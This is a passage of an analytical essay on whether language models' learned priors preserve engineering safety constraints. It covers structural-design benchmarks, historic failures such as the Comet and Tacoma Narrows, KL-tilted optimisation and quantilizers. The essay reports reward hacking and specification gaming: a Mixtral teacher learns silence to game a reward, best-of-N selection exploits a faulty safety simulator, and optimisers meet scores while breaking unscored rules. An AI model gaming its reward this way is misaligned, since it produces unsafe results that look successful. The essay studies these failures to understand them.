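PE-Loop's good results are weak evidence about language models' priors, because fixed programs did most of the designing. The team ran the system with four models on 130 buildings that needed an extra core or wall. Between 77% and 91% of the designs met the limits in the main loop. The share that also passed a separate earthquake simulation varied by only 3.3 percentage points across the four models, as one might expect given the models' small role.

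On 59 other buildings, PE-Loop and a search with no language model each found acceptable designs for 98.3%. Successful runs with the language model used about 56% of the allowed evaluations, compared with 98% to 100% for the search. With the language model, 72% of designs passed a separate wind test, compared with between 19% and 31% without it. But these designs used 5.7% more concrete, which may account for some of that improvement.

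Jiang and colleagues also tested four coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, each running on the same four models. The agents could call the same physics engine up to 15 times, but they made their own design choices and decided when to stop. Their success rates ranged from 5% to 87%. This range reflects time limits as well as engineering knowledge, because some combinations of agent and model often ran out of time. In the worst combination, 93% of runs timed out.

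#### The beam clause outside the loop

After the main loop, each design also had to pass an earthquake simulation, a wind simulation and a rule on beam proportions, none of which the system had optimised for. The rule, from the Chinese seismic code, requires a beam's clear span (the gap between the columns it joins) to be at least four times its depth. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 91.3% of PE-Loop's designs passed the main loop, but only 35.6% passed everything. The beam rule removed more designs than either simulation.

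The geometry explains why. In the benchmark, a beam's default depth is 0.8 times the column width, which we can call b. If the columns stand 6 m apart from centre to centre, the clear span is 6 − b, so the rule requires

(6 − b) / 0.8b ≥ 4, which gives b ≤ 1.43 m

Wider columns make a building stiffer, which helps meet the limits that the main loop checks, but they also make the beams deeper and the gaps shorter. PE-Loop widened the columns before trying anything else, and nothing in the loop penalised the result. This is a familiar problem with optimisers, and here it came from a fixed search rather than the language model's prior.

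Jiang and colleagues then built the rule into the search, by limiting the column width and reducing the beam depth where necessary:

| Result | Rule outside the search | Rule inside the search |
|---|---|---|
| Designs that pass the main loop | 91.3% | 61.5% |
| Designs that pass the loop and the beam rule | 46.4% | 61.5% |
| Designs that pass every test | 35.6% | 45.4% |
| Average concrete per building | 5,610 m³ | 5,032 m³ |

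The first row fell because many of the earlier designs had passed only by breaking the beam rule. The last two rows improved. The rule was already in the project's database of 86 building codes, but it affected the designs only when somebody connected it to the search.

The coding agents are better evidence of what language models do, because they chose the dimensions themselves. On the 59-building set, between 43% and 51% of their otherwise acceptable designs broke the beam rule, compared with 72% for PE-Loop. Jiang and colleagues do not say whether the agents' instructions included the rule, so it is unclear whether the agents often failed to follow a stated constraint or failed to apply an unstated one from a published code. The benchmark's default also made violations easy, because an agent that widened a column without specifying the beams would get deep beams automatically.

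A design that passes every test in VB-Bench may still be unsafe. The earthquake and wind simulations use the same simplified physical model as the main loop, so an error in that model would affect all of them. The beam rule is also the only rule of its kind in the benchmark. An external check can reject a design even when a language model argues persuasively but wrongly for it, but the check tests only what its designers thought to include. For example, a simulation of power output would have passed Wentworth's fusion generator.

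### Safety factors near the top of the range

A check can also shape the designs that pass it. In *Physics-in-the-Loop*, the agents aimed for safety factors between 2 and 5. The average was 4.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.18 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.04 for Gemini 3 Flash, all above the middle of the range. The high averages could reflect caution or the way the loop works.

The first drafts were usually too strong, so the agents lowered the safety factor until it was within the range. An agent that starts at 8 and cuts the factor by a fifth each time gets 6.4, 5.1 and then 4.1, where it can stop. The task also included using as little material as possible, but the agents had no strong reason to keep revising a part once it was within the range.

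The averages themselves are hard to interpret. The researchers describe them as averages for approved designs, but their spread is too wide for that. If every value lies between 2 and 5, the standard deviation can be no larger than

√[(5 − mean) × (mean − 2)]

If every design were within the range, a mean of 4.97 would allow a standard deviation of at most about 0.3. The published figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is 1.6. If that figure is a standard deviation, the average must include designs outside the range. An average near 5 would then reflect a mixture of stronger and weaker parts and wouldn't show that the model aimed for the upper limit.

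A version without simulation feedback gives a better clue. The published percentages imply that 17 of its 27 designs were too strong, four were too weak and six were in the range. The models tended to use too much material even though the task gave them the range, which fits a cautious prior. But the sample is small, and the models ran with their extended reasoning switched off. The result also depends on the loads in the benchmark, because a model that paid little attention to the load would make a part too strong for a light load and too weak for a heavy one.

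The structures that Luo and colleagues tested also had plenty of spare strength on average before the feedback. The smallest safety factor in each structure averaged about 10.4 before the feedback and 6.7 after it, while compliance rose and material use fell by 5.8%. The average covers very different structures, so some may have been weak. Still, every truss and frame broke a code limit before the feedback, so a high average safety factor did not guarantee that a particular design met its constraints.

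## New designs and strong optimisation

An engineer depends on the model's prior for constraints that no external check covers. The prior is least reliable when a design is unlike anything in the record, or when a search optimises strongly for a high score.

### Causes and numerical limits

A failure narrative helps with a new design only if the same mechanism operates there, as fatigue does in almost any metal part under repeated load. A numerical limit usually transfers less well, because it was set for one class of product. The 6 cm limit on the gap between crib slats depends on the size of an infant. A designer of puppy pens would need a different number, although a puppy can get its head stuck in the same way.

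The de Havilland Comet, the first pressurised jet airliner, met the existing numerical requirements but still failed. It entered service in 1952, and three Comets broke up in flight between May 1953 and April 1954, killing 99 people. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, recounts the case in *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. British rules required a test of the fuselage at 1.33 times normal cabin pressure, and de Havilland tested it at twice normal pressure. But the danger came from pressurising and depressurising the cabin on every flight. Investigators traced one crash to fatigue at a squarish window, where the corners concentrated stress, and thought fatigue probably caused another. An inquiry blamed the remaining crash on a storm.

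De Havilland had also tested for fatigue, after the Comet entered service. A prototype fuselage lasted 16,000 pressure cycles, well beyond the planned life of 10,000. But the company had already used that fuselage for the test at twice normal pressure, which had made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue. Fuselages in service had never been tested at that pressure and lasted only about 1,000 flights.

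A general clause from 1948 already required the probability of a disastrous fatigue failure to be extremely remote, and the FAA suggests that the Comet broke it. The clause applied to the new aircraft but did not specify how to determine whether a fuselage complied. In 1956, a revised rule first required fatigue tests on a cabin that had not been used for strength tests. A model trained on everything published by 1950 might have recommended a fatigue test, but it would have been much less likely to recommend using a fuselage that had not been strength-tested.

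Rounding the windows was the obvious fix, but it did not prevent fatigue cracks in the Comet 2. In tests, the cracks started at rivet holes, according to the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft*. A model that had learned to look for concentrated stress could have found these cracks, which a model that had learned only to round windows would have missed.

Regulators usually write rules after failures have happened. In slides for a forum on fuselage safety, the FAA (2011) attributes changes in its fatigue requirements largely to key historical events, and its timeline marks accidents in 1954, 1977 and 1988. The coverage calculation gives zero for a kind of failure that has not happened yet, and a model can only reason about it from mechanisms learned elsewhere.

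### Bridges that outgrew their assumptions

An unfamiliar failure can also appear in a familiar type of design as engineers extend it. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* describes a 1977 study of bridge accidents by Sibly and Walker. They found that a factor that mattered little in early bridges of a given type became decisive as the bridges got larger.

At the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in 1940, that factor was the effect of wind on a light, flexible deck. The bridge was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge. Investigators concluded that the design had followed accepted practice at the time.

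Wind had caused suspension bridges to fail as early as 1818, and by the 1850s leading designers were stiffening decks to resist it. This worked so well that later designers stopped thinking about wind and gradually dropped the stiffening from their designs.

This example supports training on text, because a database of bridges standing in 1939 would have contained many slender decks that had survived, while nineteenth-century writing explained why decks needed to be stiff. But a model trained on both would also have seen much recent design writing that left out the stiffening, and it might have followed the newer practice, as with the bracket tutorials.

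Old reports would have been less useful for London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that closed three days after it opened in 2000 because it swayed sideways. Henry Petroski, writing for the steel construction institute AISC (2006), explains that the designers had assumed people load a bridge vertically. Walkers also push slightly from side to side, and on this unusually shallow bridge the sideways push dominated. Petroski calls this a previously unacknowledged failure mode. Brady notes that a footbridge in Paris had a similar problem in 1999. The Paris bridge was an arch bridge and London's was a suspension bridge, so the same mechanism can affect different types of bridge. To anticipate the problem in London, however, a designer or model would have needed a prompt report from Paris, or would have had to combine the mechanics of walking with those of slender decks.

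### How optimisation reweights the prior

Developers often train a model to earn a higher reward while penalising it for moving away from its prior. In the ideal case, the result is a tilted distribution:

π(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

Here p(x) is the prior probability of design x, r(x) is its reward, and π(x) is its probability after optimisation. The number β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model to its prior. A large β keeps π close to p, and a small one lets the reward dominate. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) derives this as the only distribution that maximises

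average reward − β · KL(π‖p)

The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from p. It is the average of log[π(x)/p(x)] over designs drawn from π. Taking logarithms of the tilted distribution gives

log π(x) = log p(x) + r(x)/β + constant

so the prior and the reward simply add, and enough reward can outweigh any prior probability above zero.

Suppose 1% of the prior's brackets have a sharp corner that will crack, and the reward covers weight but not fatigue. If the weight saved is worth 5 units of r/β, optimisation multiplies the relative weight of those brackets by e⁵, or about 148. Their share of the output becomes

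(0.01 × 148) / (0.01 × 148 + 0.99) ≈ 60%

If the prior had given them only 0.001%, their share would be about 0.15%. The table shows other cases:

| Advantage of sharp corners, in units of r/β | Output share from a 1% prior | Output share from a 0.001% prior |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007% | less than 0.00001% |
| 0 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 60% | 0.15% |
| 12 | 99.9% | 62% |

If a violation is made a thousand times rarer in the original model, about 7 extra units of reward are enough to offset the reduction, since the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. Making violations rarer therefore delays them, but only a prior probability of exactly zero would rule them out. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that even unlimited optimisation of this kind stays within what the original model can produce. However, language models normally give every possible next token at least a tiny probability,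 so this limit does not normally exclude violations.

Simple selection has a similar effect. Suppose an engineer generates 100 brackets from the 1% prior and keeps the one with the highest score. If sharp-cornered brackets always score higher, the chance of keeping one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With the 0.001% prior, the chance is about 0.1%, and the engineer would need 100,000 brackets to reach 63%.

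Defenders of text can reply that a better prior still matters, because most searches are limited and the difference between 63% and 0.1% is large. The reward may also favour sound designs, as in the top row of the table. A score from a good fatigue simulation would penalise sharp corners, so optimisation would remove most of the violations that the prior left in.

A learned reward can also help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the largest gain in true quality from best-of-N selection grew as the reward model trained on more comparisons, with a similar pattern for the tilted distribution. The growth was slow, following the square root of a logarithm. But when the score omits a constraint, as the main loop in VB-Bench omitted the beam rule, making that score more accurate doesn't help.

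### A prior that is vague about new situations

A model that imitates careful engineers cannot predict with certainty what they would refuse to do in a situation unlike any in its training data, so it gives bad options some probability, which an optimiser can then increase. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for an idealised predictor. After a simple but unprecedented event, some strategy can earn almost the highest possible reward while its KL divergence from the predictor stays small, even if the people the predictor imitates would never act that way. No real model works like this predictor, but the result suggests that novelty and optimisation each increase the risk from the other.

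The team also trained Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher, rewarding it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Training capped the KL divergence from the original model at 20 nats (units of natural logarithm) for the whole conversation. The teacher learned to stay silent, and the student then stayed silent too, which earned a neutral score of half the maximum. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, because after those the original model also assigned a high probability to further silence.

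Even a cap of 10 nats allowed a lot of silence. Ten nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if its prior probability is 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would behave this way in even one of 22,000 real conversations. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations above the 10-nat version's in 85% of comparisons. By the same arithmetic, 11.5 nats would be enough to make every bracket sharp-cornered if the prior probability of a sharp-cornered bracket were 0.001%.

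### Selection with a faulty simulator

Most real checks are right about many designs and wrong about some. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied this with a simulated robot arm. A trained model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time. A physics simulation scored each one for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The team added errors to the scoring simulation, for example by making the arm respond too strongly to commands, but kept the robot's own simulated world accurate. These are the averages over 60 tasks:

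| Method | Task completed safely | Safety constraint violated |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, faulty scoring | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, accurate scoring | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Selection helped a little even with faulty scoring, which supports the defenders of optimisation. But the errors removed about four-fifths of the reduction in violations. With more proposals to choose from, the robot also chose more unsafe movements that the simulation had wrongly rated safe. In one comparison, the number rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75.

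The overall result got worse in some tasks. On the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, with an over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75. The team chose these tasks because they showed the effect strongly, so they are not typical.

Choosing somewhat randomly among high-scoring movements, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, raised safe completion by about 4 points for two of the three kinds of error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that combining several reward models similarly reduces the exploitation of errors in language tasks but doesn't eliminate it.

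### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more formal way to limit optimisation so that the prior keeps its force. Her quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces, ranks the prior's options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their prior probabilities. No option can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

π(x) ≤ p(x) / q

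With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of sampling from the prior, even if the score ignores the harm. If 1% of the prior's brackets have sharp corners, at most 10% of the quantilizer's brackets will. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples.

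A quantilizer sacrifices some performance, since it usually passes over the highest-scoring design. It also inherits the prior's faults. If a model omits a safeguard 57% of the time, as in the earlier example with tutorials, a limit of ten times that rate has no effect because it exceeds 100%. The limit also loosens over a series of choices. Three choices, each from the top tenth, can make a particular sequence 1,000 times as likely as it was under the prior. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

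Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea in three simple games with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an optimiser learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers, which imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better at the real task than optimisers in all three games. Imitating all the demonstrations worked somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the games, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game.

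The guarantee is useful only if the demonstrations are good enough. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that people may forget to score some failures but should not forget the mistakes they often make. Tutorials full of sharp corners are not good enough demonstrations for learning a prior.

### Rockets designed against a simulator

RocketBench shows how far optimisation can take a model beyond its prior. Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, asked language models to design hobby rockets for a flight simulator. One task was to reach an altitude of 3,048 m, and the other was to land near a target several kilometres away. The prompt included the code that calculated the score, and the models could revise their designs after seeing the results. Simonds also trained the small model Qwen 2.5 7B by reinforcement learning on the same scores. These are the best scores out of 100:

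| Designer | Altitude | Landing |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 76.57 | 91.60 |
| Best general model | 75.73 (Claude 3.7) | 71.78 (o1) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B after reinforcement learning | 79.98 | 95.6 |

On the altitude task, the general models Claude 3.7 and o1 scored 63 and 64 with their first designs, while the expert scored 44. This suggests that training on text had given the models a reasonable idea of what a good rocket design looks like. The expert then improved faster and reached 76.57 by the fifth attempt, a score Claude 3.7 had not matched after 30 attempts. The expert was one person with experience of university competitions, and the general models are now old.

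Qwen's success depended much less on its initial knowledge. Its average scores rose from 19 and 2 early in training to 76 and about 94 by the end. Simonds argues that this knowledge still saved a great deal of random exploration. Even so, training changed Qwen's designs so much that good early habits that the score didn't measure could have disappeared without affecting its results.

The altitude score let a rocket make up for failing some safety requirements by doing better elsewhere. A rocket that broke in flight lost only 10 of the 100 points. The prompt specified a landing speed below 5 m/s, but the score had no cut-off there. Landing at 10 m/s instead of 5 lost 3 points, which a design could regain by being $200 cheaper. A score of 79.98 therefore doesn't establish that the rocket was safe. In the landing task, Simonds gives structural integrity a weight of 15%, so a rocket that scored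 95.6 must have stayed intact.

Other constraints had no effect on the score. The rocket's description included the size of the parachute and when it should open, but not the charge that pushes it out or the cord that holds it, so the simulator could not test whether those parts would work.

Real flights show why they matter. In *Rocketsmith*, Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026) used a language model agent and a different simulator to help design four 3D-printed rockets, which they launched in May 2026. All four flew stably, but only two landed in a condition to fly again. On one of the other two, the charge fired about four seconds late and the opening parachute tore the body apart. On the other, the sections failed to separate and the rocket hit the ground at high speed. The team traced the late charge to its delay setting, so bad design may not have caused both failures. People also guided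 the designs, made some of the parts and repaired cracks with epoxy.

RocketBench could directly test whether optimisation removes an inherited constraint. Its design checks require the body to be longer than the motor, but they don't require space for a packed parachute. Researchers could calculate that space in Qwen's designs before and after reinforcement learning. If the early designs usually left enough room and the later ones did not, training would have removed a constraint that the score did not include.
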